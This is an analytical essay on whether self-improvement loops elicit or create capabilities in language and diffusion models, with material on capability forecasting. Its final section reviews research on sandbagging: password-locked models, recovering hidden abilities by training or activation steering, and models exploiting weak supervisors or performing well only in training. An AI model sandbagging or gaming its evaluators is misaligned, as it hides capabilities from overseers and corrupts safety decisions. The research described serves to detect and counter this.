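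A model can prove a new theorem using only skills it already has. If it knows the relevant techniques and can recognise progress, it can try combinations until one works, and a proof assistant can confirm the steps. This counts as elicitation if the starting model's budget allows that much search. On this reading, the proofs of 2026 show how much a trained model can prove in a few hours, but they don't show that the last round of training expanded what it can prove.

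The other reading concerns what happens after the discovery. AlphaZero's network learned the moves its search had found, so the next search used a stronger network. A language model could learn from its proofs in the same way. Suppose each round of search finds a technique that the current model would produce once in a thousand attempts, training makes it routine, and the next technique depends on it. An evaluator who allows a few thousand attempts would see each round as elicitation. But after three rounds, the model routinely does something the original would have managed about once in a billion attempts.

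Whether the loop created new competence therefore depends on whether the evaluator compares the model with its version before the latest round or before the whole process. It also depends on whether training on a discovery teaches the model a technique it can use elsewhere. A model trained on a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture might only be able to repeat it. A direct test would train one copy of a model on the proof but not another, then give both unrelated open problems on which the proof's new construction might help.

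## Judging self-training in diffusion models

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of the noise at each step. To train one, developers add noise to real images and have a network predict the clean originals, usually with a caption or class label to go by. The network thereby learns an estimate of the score function,

$$s(x, t) = \nabla_x \log p_t(x)$$

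where *p*ₜ is the distribution of images at noise level *t*. The score gives the direction in which to change the pixels so that the noisy image becomes more probable. The sampler follows it in small steps until the noise is gone.

Researchers can build the training images themselves, so they can be certain that a model never saw a particular combination of features.

### Abilities that appear before prompts can reach them

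Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small diffusion models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles. At many points during training, they used three methods to try to generate small blue circles, which were absent from the training data. Ordinary prompting gave the colour and size in the usual form. Overprompting exaggerated the colour, for example by changing its RGB values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). A latent intervention added the component for "blue" to the network's internal representation of the prompt.

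With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs produced small blue circles almost every time after about 8,000 steps, and others never did. With either of the other methods, all five runs succeeded from about step 6,000. Park and colleagues then took the prompt-reading module from a finished model and put it into earlier versions. With this change, ordinary prompts worked from about the same point as the other methods. Between about steps 6,000 and 8,000, therefore, the model was mostly learning to connect the prompt to something it could already draw.

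This training run created the ability over about the first 6,000 steps, since none of the three methods worked before then, and elicited it afterwards. The conclusion about the early steps is less certain, because Park and colleagues measured the share of correct images, which would hide a rare success.

The same gap appeared with photographs of celebrities. In 2 million training steps, a model never learned to draw women with hats from an ordinary prompt, but latent interventions could make it draw them from about step 500,000.

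*Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh, 2025) examines how much training data a hidden ability needs, using pictures of one coloured shape partly covering another. As a feature became rarer, the models' success at drawing it fell slowly until the feature appeared in about 1% of the training images, then fell sharply. When no training image had a square in front, prompts for one failed, but steering the model's encoding of the prompt worked more than half the time.

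Steering is weaker evidence of a hidden ability here than in Park and colleagues' experiment, because Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues fitted each steering vector to images of what they wanted the model to generate, and those images are an outside input. But the vector could not supply everything, since average success fell below 30% even with steering when the training captions named fewer than two of the four features.

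### Collapse, and steering away from it

Training an image model on its own output usually makes it worse. In 2023 a group at Rice University and Stanford named the problem Model Autophagy Disorder, by analogy with mad cow disease. According to the summary in *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026), the group found that either quality or variety collapsed within a few rounds unless every round included enough fresh real images. Small errors compound, so if each round shrinks the variance of some feature to 80% of its previous value, only 11% of the original variance is left after ten rounds.

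Alemohammad, Humayun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data*, found a use for the damage. Their method, SIMS, fine-tunes a copy of the model on the model's own images and then steers away from the copy. If *s*ᵣ is the original model's score, *s*ₛ the copy's, and ω the strength of the steering, the sampler follows

$$s = (1+\omega)\,s_r - \omega\,s_s$$

A one-dimensional example shows how this can work. Suppose that the real data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The score of such a curve with variance *v* is −*x*/*v*. The original model is too narrow, with variance 0.8, so its score is −1.25*x*. The copy has shrunk by the same factor again, to 0.64, and its score is −1.5625*x*. With ω = 0.8, the combined score is −2.25*x* + 1.25*x* = −*x*, which is exactly right. (The example leaves out the intermediate noise levels.)

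The usual measure of success is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. On ImageNet photographs at 512 by 512 pixels, the original model had an FID of 2.56. Fine-tuning it on 1.5 million of its own images raised this to 6.07. Steering the original model away from this fine-tuned copy gave an FID of 1.73. A rival method, autoguidance, steers away from a smaller and less trained version of the model, and reached 1.34 on the same benchmark. Evidently, the model used for steering doesn't have to be trained on the original model's images to be useful.

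SIMS also resisted collapse in a 100-round loop on two-dimensional data, with 1,000 real points in every round. When each round added 125 synthetic points, ordinary training left the model 1.71 times as far from the true distribution as it was at the start, while SIMS at its best setting kept the distance about the same. With 1,000 synthetic points, the distance grew by a factor of 6.69 under ordinary training and 1.20 under SIMS. SIMS therefore prevented the decline only when synthetic data were a small part of the mix.

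Running two networks doubles the cost of every image. Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2025), in *Neon*, avoid this by applying the same idea to the parameters. They fine-tune the model briefly on its own images, which moves its parameters from θᵣ to θₛ, and then step the other way:

$$\theta_{\text{Neon}} = \theta_r - w(\theta_s - \theta_r)$$

This lowered a face diffusion model's FID from 2.39 to 1.12 with 18,000 synthetic images and less than 1% extra training. It also lowered the FID of xAR-L, which generates images token by token instead of by diffusion, from 1.28 to 1.02.

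The improvement depended on where the images came from. One model's FID fell from 1.97 to 1.38 with its own images, to 1.59 with images from a different type of model, and not at all with corrupted photographs. A language model in the "latent capability resurfacing" experiments also learned most from its own text, but its training moved it towards that text, whereas the diffusion model's training moves it away from the images.

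### When the reverse step hurts

The Neon paper includes a proof that reversal helps whenever the sampler favours the images to which its model assigns the highest probability. Goyal and Yadav (2026), in *When Should Self-Training Be Reversed?*, found a gap in this proof. It accounts for how the sampler distorts the model but not for where the model stands relative to the data, which also affects whether reversal helps.

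In the bell curve example, if the original model is too wide, with variance 1.25, and its copy shrinks by the same factor as before, to 1, the copy matches the data exactly. Steering away from the copy with ω = 0.8 gives a score of −0.64*x*, or a variance of 1.56, so the model ends up further from the data than it began. Goyal and Yadav confirmed this with 30 pairs of small diffusion models, each with one model too narrow and one too wide. Reversal improved every narrow model and worsened every wide one.

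They also found that reversal can improve images without improving the model. In one experiment, they used a sampler that exaggerated the score by 10%. Reversal improved the images from all 30 models in each of four set-ups, but in 16 or 17 of the 30, it worsened the images that the same model produced with an accurate sampler. Training had given the model an error that cancelled the sampler's error. In another experiment, reversal improved every model's images when the sampler took 10 steps but worsened them when it took 980. A fair test of such a loop should therefore use the best sampler for the starting model, just as a fair test of a language model should use a tuned temperature.

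### A frozen model that guides itself

In the method of Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Frozen Pixel-Space Diffusion Model Can Guide Itself with Its Own Samples*, the original network doesn't change at all. They attach a small adapter to one of its middle layers and train only the adapter, on a million images that the network has made. The adapter predicts a coarse version of the clean image, *x*_inter, which has the right overall structure but less fine detail than the network's final prediction, *x*_final. The sampler then exaggerates the difference, with *w* above 1:

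$$x_{\text{guided}} = x_{\text{inter}} + w\,(x_{\text{final}} - x_{\text{inter}})$$

The table gives FID for their JiT-H/16 model. "Standard guidance" is a common technique that pushes each prediction away from the one the model would make without a class label.

| Training images for the adapter | Without standard guidance | With standard guidance |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 7.15 | 1.86 |
| Real photographs | 2.51 | 1.78 |
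| The model's own images | 2.26 | 1.67 |

Standard guidance alone reaches 1.86 with no further training, so the gain to explain is the one from 1.86 to 1.67, not the larger fall from 7.15 to 2.26. An adapter trained on photographs achieves nearly half of that gain, so part of the benefit comes from exaggerating fine detail and not from anything special in the synthetic images. I would call this elicitation, because the frozen network already computed both the coarse structure and the detail, and the adapter only lets the sampler compare them.

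### What a better FID can prove

To calculate FID, a program runs real and generated images through Inception, an image classifier, and records the classifier's internal features. It then compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of those features in the real set (*r*) and the generated set (*g*):

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_r - \mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

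A program that returned the reference photographs would get an FID of zero, the best possible score. Excellent pictures of something missing from the reference set would tend to worsen a model's score. FID can therefore show that a loop recovered parts of the reference data that the model had rendered poorly or rarely, but it can't show that the loop went beyond that data.

Neon's other measurements are consistent with recovery. As *w* grows, precision (the share of generated images that resemble real ones) falls, while recall (the share of real images that the model can roughly match) rises to a peak near the value of *w* that gives the best FID. The model generates more of the kinds of image it had been underproducing, with some loss of quality.

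These loops might exceed their data in a weaker sense. A training set is only a sample from a distribution, and a loop could bring a model closer to that distribution than ordinary training on the sample would. Neon offers some evidence of this. A model trained on 30,000 small photographs and then corrected reached an FID of 1.87, nearly matching the 1.85 of an uncorrected model trained on 50,000.

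Goyal and Yadav's theory suggests why this is possible without new images. When a model estimates many dimensions from relatively few examples, its distribution tends to be far too narrow in some of them. Widening the distribution then helps on average, whatever the images show. Alemohammad and colleagues chose the strength of this correction, *w*, by measuring FID against real images. Those measurements add very little outside information, but they determine how much to widen the distribution, and they would also have shown that widening was a mistake if the model had already been too wide.

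A model would go beyond its training distribution if, for example, it drew small blue circles after training only on the other three combinations of size and color. A direct test would be to apply SIMS or Neon to Park and colleagues' models before step 6,000, when none of the three prompting methods worked, and count the small blue circles they draw.

### Image models trained on a reward

Prompts whose contents can be checked allow a closer comparison with RLVR. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning, using rewards from a detector that checks objects, counts, colours and positions. On 398 new prompts, two automatic judges accepted 68.0% of the trained model's images and 41.2% of the starting model's. A perfect picker would need to choose from about 7.5 of the starting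 model's images to match a single image from the trained model.

When people looked through the images, the results behind this average differed sharply depending on whether the prompt specified a position. For the four fifths of prompts that did not, three images from the starting model were as good as one from the trained model. For prompts that did, such as one object to the left of another, people found a correct image among eight from the starting model only 52% of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92% of the time.

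With up to 128 attempts per prompt, both models solved 362 prompts. Only the trained model solved another 20, and only the starting model solved 3 (or 5, under stricter rules for judging colours and counts). Bhatnagar then gave the starting model 1,024 attempts at each of the 20, and it solved 10. Eight of the 10 it failed combined a position with unusual colours, such as a green laptop left of a pink pizza. If failing all 1,024 attempts means the starting model lacked the ability, training created an ability on at most 2.5% of the prompts. The true share may be smaller, because people checked the starting model's images only if the automatic judges had accepted them, and the judges reject some correct images.

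Under the reweighting formula, a right-or-wrong reward should multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every prompt. In these results, training multiplied the odds by about six on average, but the factor varied between prompts far more than chance would explain, and it was larger where the starting model was weaker. With a single factor, accuracy would have been 61.5% instead of 68.0%. One plausible reason is that practice at placing some objects carried over to others, which the formula doesn't account for.

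The choice of judge could have reversed the conclusion. Bhatnagar had a separate vision-language model pick the best of 16 images from the starting model, and people found these picks 5.5 points less accurate than single images from the trained model. The gap was 10.8 points when measured with a detector much like the one that supplied the reward. But when the judge was a vision-language model similar to the one that picked the images, the starting model's picks scored 0.5 points higher than the trained model's images.

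Bhatnagar describes a concurrent study by Wang and Ying, which found that the gains from such training shrink or reverse as the starting model gets more attempts. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) reports that most reward-training methods for image models overlook a severe loss of variety. Both findings match the pattern in language models.

### How far the parallel with language extends

Diffusion can also produce text, by filling in masked words over several steps. *SelFusion* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran a small model of this kind twice on each training example, with fewer words masked in one pass than in the other. For each word, the pass with the more reliable prediction taught the other. On one set of instructions, the model scored 21.4 for word overlap with reference answers, compared with 18.8 after ordinary fine-tuning. The loop still depends on outside data, because the correct word from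 the training data decides which pass is the teacher. The higher score could also mean either that the model gained an ability or only that it came closer to the expected phrasing.

The image results on self-training apply only partly to language models, because the two kinds of model are built for different purposes. Sharpening can help a language model with a mathematics problem, which usually has one right answer. An image model is supposed to reproduce the full variety of its data, so sharpening it is an error, and SIMS and Neon improve results by correcting that error. Their success is not evidence that language models should be trained away from their own answers. Such training might restore some lost variety, but it could also make the best answer less likely.

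These experiments also don't test long reasoning. Placing a laptop beside a pizza combines a few features in one picture, whereas a proof may need hundreds of steps that each depend on the last. Park and colleagues show that a model can have the ability to combine familiar features before prompting elicits it, but testing whether a loop can teach a model to build longer arguments calls for tasks with a checker.

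## What the distinction changes in capability forecasts

Forecasts of AI capabilities depend partly on how much a given starting model can improve with more training. If self-improvement loops only elicit existing knowledge, the starting model's success rate over many attempts limits the single-attempt accuracy that training can reach. Gains slow as accuracy approaches that limit, and further progress requires a better pretrained model. If loops create new competence, that limit doesn't apply, and progress depends on the amount of training compute and the supply of tasks that a checker can grade.

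### One model, two forecasts

Suppose a starting model solves 30% of a set of problems on a single attempt and 70% within 256 attempts. A developer trains it by reinforcement learning, and after one unit of compute it solves 50% on a single attempt. The table shows single-attempt accuracy under two invented forecasts that both match this result. The elicitation forecast levels off at 70% and the creation forecast at 100%.

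| Training compute (units) | Elicitation forecast (%) | Creation forecast (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.25 | 38 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 42 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 57 | 61 |
| 4 | 62 | 73 |
| 8 | 66 | 83 |
| 16 | 68 | 91 |

Up to one unit, the forecasts differ by less than 2 points, which is within the standard error of a test with 500 problems. At 16 units they are 23 points apart, but the developer can use pass@256 to distinguish them at one unit. If training has only made old solutions more frequent, pass@256 should still be about 70% or lower, so a rise to 80% would be evidence against the elicitation forecast.

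The 70% ceiling depends on the number of attempts allowed, since the same model might solve 78% within 1,024 attempts. A forecaster should therefore estimate the ceiling using about as many attempts as the run will draw.

The two forecasts also differ on which developments matter. Under the elicitation forecast, the important one is the next pretrained model. If that model solves 85% within 256 attempts, the ceiling moves to 85%. Under the creation forecast, a developer can keep improving its existing model with more compute and better checkable tasks.

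### What predicts a gain

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) tested how much pretraining a model needs before reinforcement learning works. The researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved checkpoints, and trained the checkpoints separately by reinforcement learning. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy on grade-school mathematics from about 2% to about 18%. Some runs from the early checkpoints never improved, and the reported scores exclude them.

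The checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. On the harder MATH benchmark, the gain from reinforcement learning depended more on the pretraining data than on model size. A 4-billion-parameter model started with a higher score than a 1-billion-parameter model but gained no more. Adding 10 billion tokens of math-heavy and reasoning-heavy text to the smaller model's pretraining substantially increased its gain. This matches the elicitation forecast, although the extra text may also have taught component skills that reinforcement learning then combined.

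Another result from Bansal and colleagues supports the creation forecast. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretrained checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When they applied supervised fine-tuning first, the fine-tuning raised pass@32 considerably and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly. They conclude that the narrowing seen in other studies comes from the fine-tuning stage. But they tested at most 32 attempts, and in several earlier comparisons the starting model caught up only after hundreds of attempts. The rise in pass@32 could therefore reflect rare solutions becoming common.

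A score before training may also predict the score after training without predicting the gain, because better models tend to stay better even if training adds the same amount to all of them. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, separated predicting the gain from predicting the final score, using 18 models trained from two starting models with 1.5 billion parameters each. Most of the trained models came from different research groups, with different data and algorithms. Duan looked at competition problems that a starting model solved at least once but in fewer than about one in ten attempts, and measured how much each trained model improved on each problem.

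Runs from the same starting model largely improved on the same problems. Duan used the consistency between groups of runs to calculate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation that any predictor could be expected to reach with their average gains. The ceiling was about 0.9 for both starting models, but gains on the same problems correlated at only 0.25 between the two models. The gain on a problem therefore depended heavily on the starting model, not just on the problem itself.

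Signals available before training were much weaker. The starting model's success rate on a problem correlated with its gain at only 0.19 for one starting model and 0.29 for the other. A larger model's success rate did better, at 0.52 and 0.45. If a signal has correlation ρ with the average gain and the noise ceiling is *c*, the share of the predictable variation it captures is

$$\frac{\rho^2}{c^2}$$

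The best signal from one starting model captured 0.30 of the predictable variation in gains (ρ = 0.52, with a ceiling of 0.95 on the problems used for this comparison). The best result for the other starting model was 0.24. The same signals captured 0.54 and 0.58 of the predictable variation in final accuracy, so final accuracy is much easier to predict than gains. In 17 of 18 cases, the gains of one existing trained model predicted a new run's gains better than the best signal from the starting model did.

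Pass@k can suggest how much a model could improve, but not which problems it will improve on. Qu's component tests and the collapse step of majority-vote training are other attempts to predict gains. Duan's result fits both forecasts, since separate runs might improve the same problems either because the starting model already had their solutions or because it had the parts from which training could build them. Duan's main analysis leaves out the problems that the starting model never solved, which could best distinguish these explanations.

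### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Developers can also forecast a run by fitting a curve to its early results. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used an S-shaped curve for accuracy *R* after compute *C*:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here *R*₀ is the starting accuracy, *A* is the plateau, *C*_mid is the compute at which accuracy has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. The forecasts in the table use this formula with *B* = 1. The elicitation forecast has *A* = 0.7 and *C*_mid = 1, and the creation forecast has *A* = 1 and *C*_mid = 2.5.

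Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted accuracy over the rest. They measured accuracy on 1,000 problems held out from the training data, so this success applies mainly to new problems of the same kind. Within those limits, a forecaster can predict the effect of the next doubling of compute without deciding whether training elicits existing knowledge or creates new competence.

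The plateau depends on the combination of model, data and training method, so it isn't necessarily the limit of what the starting model knows. Khatri and colleagues raised the fitted plateau from 0.52 to 0.61, with the same starting model and problems, by doing the calculations in the network's last layer at higher numerical precision. Three repeated runs of their final recipe suggested an error of about 0.02 in a fitted plateau, so the increase was well outside the noise. Longer answers, larger training batches and a larger model also raised the plateau. In their final recipe, the precision fix made little difference for the same model, which suggests that other parts of the recipe had dealt with the same problem.

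A newer study shows how uncertain the plateau itself can be. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems, and trained another copy on the same problems plus 5,000 in programming. They fitted the S-shaped curve to the first 200 steps, and also fitted a line in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points:

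$$R(C) = R_0 + b\log(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *b* is the slope, and *C*_ref is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score. The curve and the line were often almost indistinguishable over those 200 steps. Cheng and colleagues then extended both runs to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on mathematics followed the line more closely, while the one trained on both subjects began to level off on several tests. Both runs started from the same model, so levelling off is weak evidence that a starting model has no abilities left to elicit.

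The fitted plateaus are also well below the ceiling that repeated sampling suggests. On AIME 2024, the plateau was 36% for the mathematics-only run and 47% for the mixed run, but the starting model had solved 27 of the 30 problems (90%) at least once in 1,024 attempts. A forecaster who assumed that training would elicit all those occasional successes reliably would have predicted far too high a score.

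For the mixed run on programming problems, the plateau was 49% when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours and 38% when they measured it in training steps. For the mathematics-only run, the fit put the programming plateau at 100%, the highest value the procedure allowed, because the early data showed too little slowing to locate a plateau. The 100% figure therefore doesn't mean the model would eventually solve every problem.

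Cheng and colleagues also measured whether training changed how many problems the model could solve given many attempts. After training on mathematics, the model solved 25 AIME 2024 problems within 1,024 attempts, down from 27. On BoxNet, a planning task that the starting model rarely solved, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%, while single-attempt accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9%. *Beyond Compression* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Further training raised success over many attempts on AIME 2025 and 2026, but success on easier competition problems was already too high to rise much.

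The BoxNet result is evidence against treating the starting model's pass@1,024 as a fixed ceiling, even though single-attempt accuracy stayed far below it. For a forecaster, the ceiling has moved whether or not the model learned a new strategy. The result does not prove that it did, since Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model chooses its existing strategies can raise coverage on one set of problems and lower it on another.

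### What post-training is worth in compute

If training after pretraining only elicits existing knowledge, its value can be expressed as the amount of extra pretraining that would have produced the same score. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues made this kind of estimate for techniques such as better prompts, tools and ways of choosing among answers. They estimated that most techniques improved results on the relevant benchmark by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

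Those figures are now mostly of historical interest, because developers have since made reinforcement learning a major stage of training. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. An equivalent current figure is hard to find, and a single multiplier would be hard to interpret. In the example, if training only elicits existing knowledge, the multiplier is capped by the amount of pretraining needed to reach 70% on a single attempt, however long the run. If training creates new competence, the multiplier keeps growing with the run, and there might even be tasks on which no realistic amount of extra pretraining would match the result.

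*A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) warns that a higher benchmark score can come from a higher plateau, a faster approach to the same plateau, or a change in what the test measures. This caution applies to any such conversion. For example, a fivefold multiplier that came from fixing the answer format would not help predict whether another fivefold gain will follow.

### The forecasting record

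Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Aaronson reported that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

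Forecasts for 2025 alone were more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also fairly close on several other benchmarks, but they underestimated the result on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, by 20 points. Much of the recent underestimation therefore concerns progress in 2026.

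At least one argument for fast progress did rely on reinforcement learning. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) looked back in August at reasons to expect that scaling up reinforcement learning would bring a jump in capabilities that year. One sign of a jump would have been models that succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person eight hours, but this had not happened. The length of task that models could complete was doubling about every 135 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024, which was faster but not a jump. This is evidence against a simple version of the creation forecast, in which more reinforcement learning soon brings a jump. Steady creation is still possible, since it could look much the same as steady elicitation from improving pretrained models.

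Todd's forecasts did not depend on choosing between elicitation and creation. He expected pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer computation at test time, and better software around the models to all keep contributing. He attributes his errors mainly to doubting that the faster trend since 2024 would last and to misjudging how benchmark scores rise along a logarithmic curve. All four sources of progress were changing at once, so the record can't show how much reinforcement learning would have achieved with an old pretrained model.

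The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts sharply earlier in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

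Their extrapolations use the quality of AI models' research judgement, how much AI speeds up employees, and the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The group's earlier method, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), used the length of tasks models could complete, the models' effect on programmers' speed, or company revenue to estimate the effective compute needed to automate coding. None of these quantities shows whether a gain came from eliciting existing knowledge or creating new competence.

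The distinction could still affect the forecast indirectly. If reinforcement learning mostly elicits existing knowledge, automated researchers will eventually also have to improve pretraining, and a large pretraining run takes time and hardware even when AI designs it. If reinforcement learning creates new competence, they could get further by building tasks and checkers for an existing model. An extrapolation from the past few years reflects the mixture of pretraining and reinforcement learning that developers were using, and it could fail if that mixture changes.

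### Gains without new pretraining

The elicitation forecast allows large and sudden gains, even though it has a ceiling. In the example, a model that solves 30% of problems on a single attempt could reach 68% with no new pretraining. Someone who had seen only the single-attempt score would probably mistake the improved model for a new generation.

The distinction matters most for models whose developers have published the parameters, since anyone with enough computing power can continue the training. In Duan's study, 16 of the 18 trained models were public versions that various groups had made from two public starting models. Even a correction to the training software can sometimes make a large difference to what a run achieves, as Khatri and colleagues' precision fix did.

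*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve models' recall on several sets of trivia questions. The trained models did much better than their starting models with up to 64 attempts per question, but the gap narrowed as the number of attempts approached 256. The training seems mostly to have made it easier for the models to retrieve facts they already stored.

A forecast for a released model should therefore include its success rate over many attempts as well as on one, and state the number of attempts. In the example, a developer who planned only for the 30% that the model solves today would be unprepared for abilities that another group could elicit next month. Training may not raise single-attempt success to the pass@256 rate, as the AIME plateaus show, but a high pass@256 indicates what abilities might appear before anyone pretrains a new model.

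## What the distinction changes in tests for sandbagging

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it can do dangerous things, such as breaking into computer systems, and use its scores to help choose safeguards. The scores are misleading if the model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2025) found that capability tests are vulnerable to this. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) points out that a developer could also deliberately train a model to hide an ability, or accidentally hide one in a failed attempt to remove it.

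One test for sandbagging is to train the model a little on the task. If its score jumps, the model may have been withholding the ability. But the training may instead have taught the model something new, in which case the jump isn't evidence of sandbagging. Even if the training elicited an existing ability, the model may not have been withholding it, because ordinary tests miss many abilities in models that aren't sandbagging. For example, Qwen3-30B-Instruct, which nobody suspects of sandbagging, gained 12.9 points in programming from training on its own unchecked answers.

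### Models with a known hidden ability

To measure how well training brings out a hidden ability, researchers need models known to have one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built them by fine-tuning models to answer well when the prompt contains a password and about as badly as a much weaker model when it doesn't. They then tried to recover the ability without the password, using the score with the password to measure how much there was to recover.

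They say a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, which puts the ability within the model's accessible support. Asking for the work of a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not, because the dictionary supplies the ability being tested.

Greenblatt and colleagues locked 7-billion-parameter models on programming, competition mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. On the first three tasks, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. A model could hardly learn to solve a test set of about 2,500 mathematics problems from four worked solutions, so the training elicited ability the model already had. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a choice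 among four letters carries so little information and is easy to memorise.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up scoring higher than Llama but often far below what they scored with the password, however many demonstrations they saw. A score that stops rising during training may therefore reflect the limits of the demonstrations rather than the limits of the model.

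Worked examples in the prompt did not unlock these models. Prompting has unlocked other models on multiple-choice questions, but steering has not. Locks made by circuit breaking, a kind of retraining that pushes a model's internal representations away from their original values, are harder to undo. Combinations of prompting methods still worked quite well against these locks on multiple-choice questions, but only training worked well in programming.

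### Elicitation without good demonstrations

Reinforcement learning is an alternative when no one can write good demonstrations but someone can recognise good answers. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model write 640 answers per round, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and bug explanation, provided the model's initial visible answers were good enough. It did worse in mathematics, where those answers were very poor.

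Self-improvement loops have the same limitation. If a locked model gives a right answer once in 100,000 attempts, the run's 32,000 answers have about a 27% chance of including at least one. The training could therefore easily miss an ability that is fully present.

Future evaluators may also be less capable than the models they test. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) examined this case with competition mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming. Weaker models supplied the demonstrations and judged the quality of answers. When the supervisor was only moderately weaker, supervised fine-tuning on its demonstrations restored nearly all of the sandbagging model's performance. When the supervisor was much weaker, fine-tuning stopped the sandbagging but did not fully restore performance, and reinforcement learning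 then restored the rest.

Neither method was reliable alone. Reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning almost always taught the model to exploit the weak supervisor's mistakes instead of doing better work. The combination also failed if the model could tell training from deployment, because it could then perform well in training and resume sandbagging in deployment.

A weak supervisor makes the result easier to interpret, because a trained model that ends up far better than the model that wrote its demonstrations can't simply have copied the extra ability. Reinforcement learning might still have created some of that ability, so this argument is strongest when fine-tuning alone produces the gain.

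### Restoring an ability without training

Changing a model's internal computation while it runs, without changing its weights, avoids the question of what training taught it. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, did this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They made the models sandbag on easy science questions using either prompting, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or circuit breaking.

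For each model, they compared the average activations when it answered honestly and when it sandbagged. The difference gives a direction in the network's internal representation. As the model sandbagged, their program reset its position along that direction to the honest average, at a single layer. They measured recovery as

$$R = \frac{a_{\text{adjusted}} - a_{\text{sandbagging}}}{a_{\text{honest}} - a_{\text{sandbagging}}}$$

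where *a* is accuracy. If a model scores 90% when honest and 30% when sandbagging, an adjustment that raises it to 60% has a recovery of one half.

Across 33 runs with the first three kinds of sandbagging, the median recovery was 96%, and 28 runs recovered at least 70%. The program made the same adjustment for every question, so the adjustment could not have contained the answers, and the recovery is strong evidence of elicitation. On circuit-broken models, the median recovery was only 2%. A second method, which inserts stored activations from a prompt containing the password, restored those models completely, but it is mathematically equivalent to giving them the password.

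Both methods require examples of the model answering honestly, which an evaluator with an unfamiliar model does not have. Tan and colleagues leave open whether the correct answers alone could replace those examples.

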